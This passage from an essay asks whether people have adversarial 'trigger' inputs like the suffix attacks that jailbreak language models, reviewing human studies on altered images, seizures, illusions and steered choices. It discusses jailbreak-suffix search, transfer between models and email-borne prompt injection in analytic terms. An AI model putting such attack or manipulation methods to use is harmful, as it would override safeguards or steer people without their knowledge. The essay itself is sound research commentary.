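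Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than these figures suggest. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing should match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone who matched it at least twice, and half of those who matched it once, as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing under this rule. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half of them.

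Ten per cent is still five times the chance rate, so something in the patterns must have guided people. Dujmović and colleagues suspected simple features such as colour. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, and a network had labelled it a volcano. That label is easy to pick when the others are a bagel and a keyboard, but harder when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. In an experiment with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, guessing would have matched the network's label 25% of the time. People picked it 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% when the researchers had chosen others that also suited the pattern.

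This test is somewhat biased because the researchers picked the rival labels by eye. If a rival label suits a pattern better than the network's label does, people will prefer it, and agreement can fall below chance even if they see some of what the network responds to. Two other results don't have this weakness. Dujmović and colleagues tested different patterns that the network assigned to the same ten categories, chosen because people found them the least convincing, and agreement fell below chance even with random labels. They also generated their own static-like images for two networks and asked people which of three images belonged to a given category, and people did no better than guessing.

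Evidently, only some of the patterns contain features that people can use. But these experiments don't directly test whether people can be fooled, because, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, anticipating a network's mistake is very different from making it. A participant can correctly guess that a network labeled some orange stripes a baseball while still seeing orange stripes.

### Pictures that do change what people report

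Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported the strongest effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks, which developers repeatedly attack and train to give the right label anyway. A faint texture no longer changes such a network's answer, so an attacker has to alter features that the network still relies on. These may be closer to the features that people use.

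The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal, including dogs, birds, crabs and insects. No random patterns followed the pictures, and the correct answer was always available for the altered animal photographs. Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of each alteration,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to the $j$-th of the picture's 150,528 values. At a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers chose a different animal in advance, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

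The effect depended on the direction of the change, as it had for the networks that read handwritten digits. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of up to the same size don't alter people's answers. At that size, blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal had no noticeable effect, and neither did using an ordinary network to target that animal. The effective changes disrupted people's answers about as much after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 100.

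Large differences between the experiments may explain why the result about ordinary networks seems to contradict that of Elsayed and colleagues. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks with a blurring layer to make each alteration, allowed larger changes, and tested people at the limit of what they could see. Veerabadran and colleagues also used ordinary networks, but their side-by-side comparison could detect effects far too weak to show up when people choose from nine animals.

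A size of 30 is small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130. An alteration of that size could change every value in the picture by about 7.7% of the range, or turn 300 pixels from black to white. The crocodile test allows each value to change by at most 1%, which limits the size to 3.9, so Gaziv and colleagues' alterations were nearly eight times the limit. With their most effective network, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a size of about 9, still more than twice the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, but it comes closer than the others to what the conjecture rules out, because the researchers chose the category and people reported it.

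It isn't clear that those people were wrong. If an alteration turns part of a dog's fur into something that looks like a crab, "crab" may be a fair description of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues considered this problem and answered that people with unlimited time still recognised the original object. Gaziv and colleagues can't give that answer, because their effect lasted as long as they tested it. The alterations that affect people most strongly are also the hardest to describe as causing a mistake.

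The effect extended beyond photographs of the kind the networks were trained on. People gave the answer the researchers had chosen 55% of the time when the starting images were pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were random noise. The researchers also had some success targeting two animals at once, so that people divided their answers between them. They don't claim that every category can be reached from every picture, and they don't know which changes would work on everybody. They could search for changes only on networks that imitate human vision imperfectly, so they regard their figures as lower bounds on people's sensitivity. People needed a change about twice as large as a comparable network did.

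### Universality, transfer and control in people

An alteration designed by a program can thus affect a person's answer, but the three experiments that altered photographs had very different results on the measures used for trigger strings.

| Experiment | Universality | Transfer from networks to people | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Low: a new alteration for each picture | Weak but reliable in brief glimpses | Low: more errors, and a lean between two answers |
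| Veerabadran and colleagues | Low: a new alteration for each picture | Very weak but reliable with unlimited time | Very low: 52% against 50% at the smallest size |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Low: a new alteration for each picture, though the method worked on many kinds of picture | Strong from adversarially trained networks, but not from ordinary ones | Moderate: an animal chosen in advance, 60% of the time |

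These alterations scored low for universality, which distinguishes them from trigger strings, which are fixed. None of these researchers tested whether adding one alteration to any photograph would push people towards the same answer. The work on universal adversarial perturbations showed that such alterations exist for networks.

The most surprising result is that the alterations transferred. They pushed people in the intended direction even though the programs never had access to anyone's brain. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed the same pictures to separate groups of people, some pictures swayed every group, though not equally.

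Even in the strongest experiment, altering the images gave limited control over people's responses. Participants had agreed to name what they saw, and the alteration influenced which name they gave. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy in the same way, but they tested only whether pictures looked more like cats, trucks and other objects.

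## Seizures, illusions, exaggerated signals and stimuli designed to steer choices

Altered photographs can sway what people report. Flashing lights can have a more severe effect, causing seizures and loss of consciousness in some people. In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with a few seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue light. According to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, 685 children had seizures while watching it.

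People who think that humans have something like trigger strings often mention seizures, illusions and the exaggerated signals that fool animals. Researchers have also used programs to build or select stimuli. The five conditions for a trigger string apply to all of these with one adjustment. The stimulus still has to be short, fixed, meaningless and reliable, but it has to make people see, say or do something contrary to what they know or intend, rather than work against safety training.

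### Photosensitive seizures

A person with photosensitive epilepsy has an overexcitable brain, and a seizure can start once a stimulus activates enough neurons in the visual cortex. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that each part of the visual field corresponds to a part of the cortex, so a flash that fills more of the screen activates more neurons. The light doesn't have to mean anything to the viewer to trigger a seizure.

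Accounts of what the children saw differ. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes six seconds of red and blue light at 12 flashes a second. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports four seconds of red and cyan at the same rate, and *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* reports 15 flashes a second. All three describe red alternating with a bluish colour more than ten times a second.

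By an often-cited estimate, about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. The broadcast's audience was especially vulnerable because photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25. Many more people, an estimated 0.3% to 8% of the population, show an abnormal brain response to flashing light without having the condition. Of those who went to hospital after the broadcast, 76% had never had a seizure before.

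The effect is fairly reliable in a susceptible person (doctors use flashing lights to diagnose photosensitivity), but most people are not susceptible. Flicker or stripes may give other people a headache or make them uncomfortable, depending partly on how tired or stressed they are.

Someone using flashing light to affect people also has almost no choice of outcome. The closest symptom to a controlled action is what *Reflex Epilepsy* calls "compulsive attraction". About 10% of patients with seizures set off by television feel drawn towards the screen before the convulsion begins, but nobody could use the light to make them do something else, such as walk to the door. The broadcast resembles the milder images in Langford's story, which cause convulsions, but it affected only a small minority of viewers.

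Broadcasters now follow rules that work much like a filter on a chatbot's input. The rules restrict flashes that come more than three times a second or cover more than a quarter of the screen, and television caused fewer seizures in Japan after the rules took effect. But they don't apply to everything that flashes. The report on flashing pens describes two children who had seizures after playing with a novelty pen that contained a red light.

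### Illusions as misapplied assumptions

A seizure disrupts the brain's normal activity, whereas an illusion arises while perception is working as usual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have small fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins point back along it, even to someone who has just measured both. This simple, fixed figure reliably produces the illusion, but it affects only how long the lines look.

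A common explanation of illusions, given by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, is that perception relies on assumptions that are usually right, and an illusion is an input for which they are wrong. People who live among boxes and rectangular rooms may have learned to treat such fins as corners that are nearer or further away, and so misjudge the lines. The corner explanation is doubtful, because Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2015 that children blind from birth saw the illusion within two days of an operation that gave them sight, which left them little time to learn about corners.

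The general account works better for a photograph of a dress that divided internet users in 2015. Some people saw white and gold, and others saw blue and black. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the cloth and the lighting:

$$\text{light reaching the eye} = \text{reflectance of the cloth} \times \text{illumination}$$

Suppose part of the dress sends the eye 1.2 times as much blue light as yellow. A viewer who assumes the lighting was bluish, with the same ratio of 1.2, will see cloth with a ratio of $1.2/1.2 = 1$, which is white. Another viewer who assumes yellowish lighting, with a ratio of 0.8, will see cloth with a ratio of $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$, which is blue. Both viewers correct for the lighting sensibly, but the photograph doesn't show clearly which correction is right.

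Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples work in the same way, by making an input unlike those the system normally receives. This can't be the whole explanation, because random noise also makes a picture unusual, and it did little harm to the networks that read handwritten digits. An adversarial change has to exploit a particular assumption or feature that the system uses.

### Speech that people mishear

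Guan and Valiant (2019) exploited the assumption that a speaker's lips match the sound. In the McGurk effect, people hear one speech sound while watching a mouth form another, and often perceive a third. For example, someone who hears "baa" over a video of a person mouthing "vaa" may perceive "vaa" or "gaa". Their paper, *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, investigates how much ordinary speech can produce this illusion.

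The researchers first tested pairs of sounds on ten people and listed the consonants that people could mishear when shown the wrong lip movements. They then sampled 200 words from old novels, in proportion to how often each word occurs, and used the list to choose a misleading video for 147 of them. Twenty new participants misheard 10.0% of these words when they only listened, and 24.8% when they also watched the misleading videos.

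The effect also occurs in whole sentences, even though the other words help a listener guess the right one. Guan and Valiant chose about 30 sentences from *Little Women* that looked vulnerable and tested them on roughly 1,200 people online. The error rate was 13.4% with the original videos and 32.8% with the misleading ones. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates."

The researchers made videos only for the sentences they expected to work, and 23 of those videos raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. They report this as 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere give the sample size as 300, which would make it 7.7%. Either figure is a lower bound, because some of the sentences without videos might also have worked.

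These videos give little control over what people hear. The researchers counted any mistake as a success, and different listeners misheard the same sentence in different ways. The videos also don't meet the condition about meaning, because lip movements are normally good evidence of what someone is saying. Guan and Valiant say their videos aren't strictly the human equivalent of adversarial examples, because a badly dubbed clip isn't a slight alteration of an ordinary one.

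### An after-effect that lasts for months

Most illusions stop when the picture disappears, but in 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough described one that persists. For several minutes, a person alternates between looking at red-and-black vertical stripes and green-and-black horizontal ones. Afterwards, black-and-white vertical stripes look faintly green and horizontal ones faintly pink.

An ordinary afterimage fades within seconds or minutes, but the McCollough effect can last far longer. Jones and Holding reported in 1975 that about 15 minutes of viewing the coloured stripes produced an effect still measurable nearly three months later in people who hadn't looked at the test stripes in the meantime.

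McCollough also found that if only one eye had seen the coloured stripes, the other eye saw no tint. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that when an effect doesn't pass from one eye to the other, vision researchers infer that it probably arises before the brain combines the signals from both.

The coloured stripes carry no message, and whoever shows them can choose which colour goes with which direction, so they come close to a meaningless input that makes a lasting, chosen change in a brain. However, the change is tiny and takes 15 minutes of staring to produce. The effect resembles a planted trigger more than a string found by search, because the coloured stripes act like training examples and ordinary black and white stripes then bring out the response.

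### Exaggerated signals

Some stimuli change how strongly an animal or person wants to act, whereas illusions change what they perceive. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied such stimuli in birds. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In experiments published around 1950, Tinbergen and his colleagues offered chicks cardboard heads and other objects. A thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, which are shore birds, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own.

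Supernormal stimuli are exaggerated signals that draw a stronger response than natural ones. A gull chick doesn't need an accurate idea of a gull to get fed. A tendency to peck more at longer, thinner and redder things works if nothing in the nest except the parent's bill is long, thin and red. The tendency can go wrong only when an experimenter offers something outside the natural range. In this respect it resembles the "non-robust features" that Ilyas and colleagues described in image classifiers.

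Popular writers often apply the idea of exaggerated signals to fast food, pornography and cartoon characters with huge eyes, but the experimental evidence for people is more modest. In 2009, Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to give them rounder faces and larger eyes, and adults rated these babies as cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after them. In a 2019 trial by Hall and colleagues, 20 adults ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on ultra-processed meals than on less processed ones, although both diets offered similar amounts of sugar, fat and fibre.

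Neither the food trial nor the baby photographs produced anything like a bird abandoning its own egg. The food had a large effect on behaviour, but the trial can't show that an exaggerated signal caused it. The processed meals also contained more energy per mouthful, for example, and people ate them faster. The baby photographs isolate the signal better, but the researchers measured only ratings.

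Supernormal stimuli are short and fixed, and they work reliably in some species. But unlike meaningless trigger strings, they mean something to the animal. A gull chick pecks at a red rod because it mistakes the rod for a sign that food is available, and pecking is a reasonable response to such a sign. Supernormal stimuli also can't produce a new kind of behaviour, only more of a response that the animal already has.

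### Images built for single neurons

Tinbergen found his rod by trial and error. Modern experimenters can use a program to search for the most effective stimulus, even for a single site in the brain.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images to control the activity of neurons in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while the monkeys looked at ordinary images, and fitted an artificial network to predict how strongly each recording site would respond to any image. They then used the network's gradients to build images predicted to produce the activity they wanted, and showed these to the monkeys. Gaziv and colleagues later used much the same approach to change which animal people reported seeing.

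Bashivan and colleagues wanted to drive a chosen site beyond the highest activity that natural images produced, and their images did so. They also tried to make one site highly active while keeping its neighbours quiet, in groups of 5 to 40 sites. They call their control of whole groups unprecedented but "not yet perfect". *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes what appears to be their dataset, with three monkeys, 640 natural images and 31 to 51 showings of each image, so the results rest on few animals but many measurements.

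Ponce and colleagues, also in 2019, managed without a model of the monkey's brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe and test the method. It combines an image-generating network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, with a genetic algorithm that improves the lists:

1. The program generates a batch of pictures and shows them to the monkey.
2. It scores each picture by how fast the chosen neuron fires.
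3. It mixes and slightly changes the lists behind the best pictures to make a new batch, then repeats the process.

The evolved pictures activated neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural photographs. Evolving pictures this way is a black-box search, like the one Liu and colleagues used on Jev. The firing rate serves as the score, which the Carnegie Mellon slides lacked for a human subject. Researchers still use the method. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, experimenters ran two such searches side by side in monkeys, showing each picture for a tenth of a second.

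The images have no ordinary meaning that explains their effect, and they can produce a response that the researchers chose in advance. But that response is a neuron's firing rate, and a neuron firing beyond its usual maximum needn't make the monkey see anything in particular, let alone do anything. The method of Ponce and colleagues also requires electrodes in the brain, so it can't be used to influence a passer-by.

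### Sentences chosen to excite the language network

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a search for human trigger strings. The researchers tried to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network, a set of brain areas that respond much more to spoken and written language than to anything else.

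Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner, which measured changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity. The researchers put the same sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded its internal activations. If $h(s)$ is the list of activations for sentence $s$, and $y_s$ is the average brain response to it, they looked for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_s \left(y_s - w \cdot h(s)\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

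The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the weights small, which stops the formula from fitting the 1,000 sentences too closely. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Predictions correlated with measurements at 0.38 on sentences left out of the fitting. Scanner noise and differences between people would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.56.

The formula can score any sentence without a scanner, so the researchers ran it on about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. The high-scoring sentences were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while the low-scoring ones were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." New participants then read both sets, along with ordinary sentences for comparison.

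| Experiment | People | High-scoring sentences | Low-scoring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of sentence mixed together | 3 | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 97.5% below |
| Each kind shown in its own blocks | 4 | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |

The effect was in the same direction in both experiments, and the sentences transferred well to people who were not involved in the search, although seven people is a small sample. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the increase in the second experiment was less than a sixth of that in the first.

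Tuckute and colleagues also tried a method closer to GCG, starting from random sentences and using gradients to change the words. In two participants, the sentences meant to raise activity raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed. Many had turned into something like lists of words, and the formula had been fitted only to real sentences.

Surprising sentences drew stronger responses from the language network than predictable ones, but only up to a point. The response was highest for sentences that readers rated as middling in grammar and plausibility, and lower for both normal sentences and badly broken ones. Earlier studies likewise found that lists of unconnected words activate these areas less than sentences do. The researchers suggest that text must be enough like language to engage the network, and that the response then grows with the effort of processing it. Gibberish would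 therefore be a poor way to excite a person's language network, whereas search programs that attack chatbots often find gibberish that works.

The sentences meet the conditions of being short and fixed, and they were reliable on average across a group of sentences. They fail the last condition, because puzzling over a strange sentence for a moment isn't a loss of control. The participants' brains worked harder or less hard as they read, but the researchers didn't measure any change in what people believed or did.

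### An adversary that arranges rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a program that learned to steer people's choices by controlling what happened after each one.

The researchers first trained a small network to imitate people, using records of 484 people playing a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network until it could push the network's choices in a given direction. They used the adversary on real people only after this training, so the method depends on what works on the network also working on people.

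In the game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a small reward. The adversary wanted them to prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It got round this rule by placing rewards on the other square when players were unlikely to choose it. Suppose that a player is 90% likely to choose the target square in each round where the adversary places a reward. Of the 25 rewards on the target, the player finds about

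$$25 \times 0.9 = 22.5$$

The player finds only 2.5 of the 25 rewards on the other square. Both squares have the same number of rewards, but the player has good reason to think that one is better.

The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary did slightly better against the imitation of people, at 76.4%. Like a trigger string, an adversary was partly specific to the system it had trained on. One built to exploit a standard learning algorithm achieved 73.4% against that algorithm but only 58.1% against the imitation of people.

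The other two experiments tested different kinds of influence:

- **Causing mistakes.** Players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could only decide when the rare symbols appeared, and it didn't see how the player was doing. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order.
- **Winning trust.** Players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its aim was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first and then kept more for itself. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A version with a different aim made the two sides' earnings more equal.

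People probably differ a good deal in how easily such methods steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modelled choices in the first two kinds of task and classed 36% of people as resistant. They report that a person's pattern of choices beforehand predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60.

Of the human cases here, the game with two squares shows the clearest control over choices, because an adversary steered players toward a square that someone else had picked in advance. It is also among the cases least like a trigger string. The adversary needed many rounds and adjusted its rewards to each player's choices, so there was no short or fixed input. The rewards also carried meaning, since a player who prefers the square that has been rewarded more often is responding sensibly to misleading evidence. The task with rare symbols is closer to a trigger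 string because its adversary did not adjust to what each player did, but that adversary caused only about two extra mistakes.

### Four kinds of effect

The cases differ most in what the stimulus changes. A physiological effect changes activity in the brain or body but needn't alter what the person perceives or wants. A perceptual effect changes how something looks or sounds. A motivational effect changes how strongly a person or animal is inclined to act, and an effect on learning changes what they expect from later experience.

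| Case | Kind of effect | Main condition that it fails | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | Physiological | Reliable only in a few people | Almost none: a seizure |
| Images for monkey neurons | Physiological | No known effect on behaviour | High over some firing rates |
| Sentences for the language network | Physiological | No known effect on behaviour | Activity goes up or down |
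| Müller-Lyer figure | Perceptual | None, if a false impression of length counts | One fixed distortion |
| Mismatched lips and speech | Perceptual | The lip movements carry information | Low: mostly unpredictable mistakes |
| McCollough effect | Perceptual, through something like learning | Takes minutes to produce | A faint tint, in colours chosen beforehand |
| Exaggerated signals | Motivational | The signal means something to the receiver | More of an existing response |
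| Arranged rewards | Learning | Neither short nor meaningless, and usually not fixed | Moderate: 70% for the chosen square |

Some cases don't fit into one row. Patients who feel drawn to a flickering screen have a motivational symptom with a physiological cause. The McCollough effect changes perception, but it lasts so long that many researchers have treated it as a form of learning. The sentences for the language network count as physiological only because a scanner measured their effect. If Tuckute and colleagues had also asked readers to recall each sentence or judge whether it was true, they might have found another kind of effect.

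## Whether the comparison between models and people holds

None of the human cases so far behaves much like a trigger string. But people have tried only a tiny share of all possible pictures and sounds, and one argument holds that real triggers must exist among the rest:

1. Language models have inputs that steer them without meaning anything.
2. They have such inputs because they are learned systems with a vast number of possible inputs.
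3. Brains are also learned systems with a vast number of possible inputs.
4. So people have inputs that steer them without meaning anything.
5. A strong enough search could find those inputs.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers who tested how people respond to briefly shown altered pictures, fears that AI will allow targeted manipulation. He takes adversarial images as a sign that very precise control of a neural system is possible. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he describes losing two hours to Twitter, where an algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He thinks he couldn't resist video, sound and text generated live for his own brain.

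His evidence about people is the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, which he puts at 2 to 3% for the faintest alterations. He also showed his audience one pair of pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the copy altered towards "cat", which would be 60% of the hands. That bias is much larger than in the experiments, but people may have copied their neighbours or preferred the picture on the right. Even getting 60% of people to pick one picture in a forced choice would be a much weaker effect than making somebody buy a chosen brand of soda, which is one of his examples.

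### Meaningless to whom

People can hardly read trigger strings, but some carry content for the model. The human counterpart would be an input that sounds like noise to outsiders but affects the person who receives it. Many inputs fit this description, such as a shout of "vigyázz", which is noise to most people but makes a Hungarian speaker look out for danger.

The argument is supposed to show that a stimulus could steer a person while meaning nothing even to that person. For the analogy to support this, there would have to be strings that mean nothing to the models they steer. Some of the strings that stop models from refusing requests may be like that, but nobody has shown it for any of them.

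A defender could instead define a trigger as something that works without giving its target a good reason to act. This fits the strings, since brackets and word fragments are no reason to answer a dangerous question. But by that standard people obviously have triggers too, because illusions, advertisements and confidence tricks all qualify. *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, shows how broad the category can get. It includes images built for single neurons, misheard speech and a study of magic tricks. The conclusion is then true, but it no longer gives us reason to expect anything new.

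### Whether a vast number of inputs is enough

A colour picture 224 pixels square has three values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about $10^{362{,}000}$ possible pictures. Even if only one in $10^{1{,}000}$ had some strange effect on people, there would be about $10^{361{,}000}$ such pictures. But the number of possible pictures doesn't by itself show that any of them has a given effect.

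But the calculation assumes that the share isn't zero, which is the point in dispute. A program could average all the values in a picture and label it "light" or "dark" using a cutoff learned from examples. It would have $10^{362{,}000}$ possible inputs but no strange triggers, and it would make mistakes only on pictures of medium brightness. So neural networks must be vulnerable because of something more specific than learning and a large input space.

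Goodfellow and colleagues attributed models' vulnerability to many tiny changes adding up in a nearly linear system. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points to gradients, which developers need for training and attackers can also use. However, gradients mainly explain why bad inputs are easy to find. Even without gradients, Liu and colleagues found suffixes that worked on Jev.

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial images to real but fragile patterns in the data, which any system trained on that data might pick up. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples are aberrations of one classifier and don't reflect any property of the data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most cases, a brain that learns from similar scenes might share some of the classifiers' weaknesses. The aberrations Nakkiran describes give much less reason to expect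 this, since a brain could have different ones or none.

The second premise has some support from experience. Researchers have found adversarial inputs for systems as varied as image classifiers, speech recognisers, chatbots and Mamba models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems can't become robust, which could leave them constantly exploiting one another. If so, it would be surprising if people were exempt. But this is only a possibility, and robustness varies a lot even among similar systems, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

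### How much gets in through the eyes

Some defenders of the comparison start from how much information the brain takes in. By rough estimates, the eyes send the brain 8 million bits a second, while deliberate behaviour such as choosing words amounts to 10. At those rates, a fifth of a second of sight would carry 1.6 million bits, enough to specify 44 hours of such behaviour.

Advertising shows that what people see and hear has at least some influence on what they do, and any change of mind is also a physical change in the brain. Defenders of the comparison therefore argue that some sequence of images should be able to push a person's neurons into a pattern that somebody else designed. They expect the sequence to look nothing like normal communication, and they admit that finding it might be extremely hard.

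These figures do show that the eyes could carry enough information. They don't show that the information would give anyone control. A string of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary carries at most

$$20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 299 \text{ bits}$$

Llama 3 was much harder to break, even though its larger vocabulary lets 20 tokens carry about 339 bits. The way a system responds to its input is what matters, and we can learn little about that from how many bits the input can carry.

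Sceptics add that sight affects behaviour mostly through recognition. A viewer recognises a dog, a friend or a cold drink, and acts accordingly. If people can recognise 30,000 kinds of thing, each recognition conveys about 15 bits, a tiny part of the information that reached the eye. An advertisement for a drink works much as seeing someone enjoy the drink would. To steer a person this way, an attacker has to make them recognise a particular thing, so the stimulus has a meaning for them. Flashing light bypasses recognition, but it causes a convulsion rather than a chosen action.

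The difference can also be described in terms of computer security, where engineers try to keep the commands that run a system apart from the data it handles. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, so an instruction hidden in an email can take over an agent meant only to read it. People are usually better at telling the two apart. For example, someone who reads "he told her to jump" doesn't take it as an instruction to jump.

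Sceptics argue that hypnosis, which may look like an exception, differs from a trigger string because a hypnotised person has to understand the suggestion, has agreed to go along with it and gradually returns to normal afterwards. They also argue that a cult is more like the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to arrange rewards than like a fixed string, because it controls much of what its members see and hear for months and adjusts to how they react.

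Models and people also receive input differently. A model receives exactly the tokens that the search found, whereas a person never sees a picture in quite the same way twice, because the distance, the lighting and the position of the eyes keep changing. Changing a single token was enough to break most of Cherepanova and Zou's strings, and a picture that fragile would hardly ever work on a person. An attacker can partly get around this by searching for alterations that still work when viewing conditions change, and Sohl-Dickstein mentions that his team also varied the geometry of the pictures when building theirs. But such a search rules out any trigger that depends on an exact arrangement.

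### The cost of searching a person

Even if such inputs exist, somebody has to find them. Suppose a search runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each, which makes 256,000 tests. Cherepanova and Zou's program could run that many on a language model in about half an hour. If each test on a person took two seconds, the same search would take

$$256{,}000 \times 2 \text{ s} = 512{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 142 \text{ hours}$$

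or nearly 18 working days of eight hours each.

The person would also get tired, learn from what they saw and perhaps work out what the experimenter wanted, so by the ten-thousandth picture their brain would be somewhat different. A model starts every test in exactly the same state, and an attacker can run copies of it on a hundred machines to go faster.

And 142 hours is far too optimistic, because it assumes that one look is enough to score a candidate. A search program can read tiny improvements from a model's probabilities, but a person only gives an answer. Suppose that a candidate shifts someone's choices from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs about

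$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

looks at that candidate. Here 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two standards, and 0.25 is the variance of an even choice. For 256,000 candidates at two seconds a look, the search would take about 80 years without a break. A better design would drop poor candidates early and save much of that time, but the person wouldn't supply a gradient to suggest good ones. Electrodes would give a better score, as they did with monkeys, but an attacker would first have to get them into somebody's head.

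The 80-year search comes to about 1.25 billion looks, but an attacker who could spread them over the 100 million users of an online platform would need only 13 from each. This method would find stimuli that work on the average user, so it couldn't exploit the quirks of one brain, but it could find a trigger that works on nearly everybody. Such triggers haven't appeared on social media so far, but that is weak evidence that there are none, because platforms have mostly chosen among posts that people made rather than searching through arbitrary patterns of pixels.

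A more capable optimiser would need fewer tests. *Claudini* reports that AI-designed search algorithms have already beaten older ones on language models. But to know which pattern would exploit a particular brain, even a very capable optimiser would need information about how that brain responds.

### Building the stimulus on a substitute

An attacker could get the information from a substitute for the target. Elsayed and colleagues used image networks, Dezfouli and colleagues used a model that imitated human players, and Tuckute and colleagues used a formula fitted to brain scans. An attacker can test a substitute millions of times, so the difficulty of testing people matters much less. How well the attack works then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

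Tests on language models give little reason to expect that strings built for a model would work on people. The strings that Meade and colleagues built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, which has the same developer and much the same design. A human brain differs from any current network far more than these two models differ from each other.

Pictures altered to fool models also misled people, so the two must share some weaknesses. But Gaziv and colleagues got strong effects only with adversarially trained networks, and alterations that fool such networks tend to look more like the target to people.

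Sceptics think this tendency weakens a common argument for human triggers, which is that the brain's wiring is so complex that some odd pattern must set it off. If the same alteration works on systems with very different wiring, they argue, it must exploit something shared by all systems that interpret pictures well, rather than an accident of one system's wiring. A stimulus that uses such shared features will probably mean something to the viewer.

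A trigger that depends on the quirks of one brain could be completely meaningless, but an attacker would have to search that brain to find it. The attacker could instead search a neural network for a trigger that depends on features brains and networks share, but that trigger will tend to look like what it makes people see.

The pattern has exceptions. Veerabadran and colleagues' faintest alterations swayed people slightly without making the pictures look like cats. Evil twins worked on several commercial models although they were mostly garbled. An attacker with a sufficiently detailed copy of one person's brain could also search it for quirks and reset it after every test. Nobody has such a copy, but the difficulty of searching a person for triggers is practical, so it can't prove that human triggers don't exist.

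### Whether people would notice

People can also stop and think. Someone who felt a sudden urge to empty their bank account after looking at a flickering poster might well find the urge suspicious. Critics of the comparison argue that people should be able to spot many strange inputs through explicit reasoning, which works well even in situations far from those in which humans evolved, such as flying a spacecraft. Adversarial examples, by contrast, make networks fail on inputs very close to their training data.

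The reply is that reasoning can also be misled, by arguments that are convincing but wrong. Quick judgement and slow reasoning can check each other, but both can fail at once, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. Someone can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

Suppose quick judgement and slow reasoning each miss 10% of manipulative stimuli. If the misses are independent, only 1% get past both, but if the same stimuli tend to fool both, the figure could be as high as 10%. An adversary will look for those stimuli. Attackers already search for single inputs that fool several models at once.

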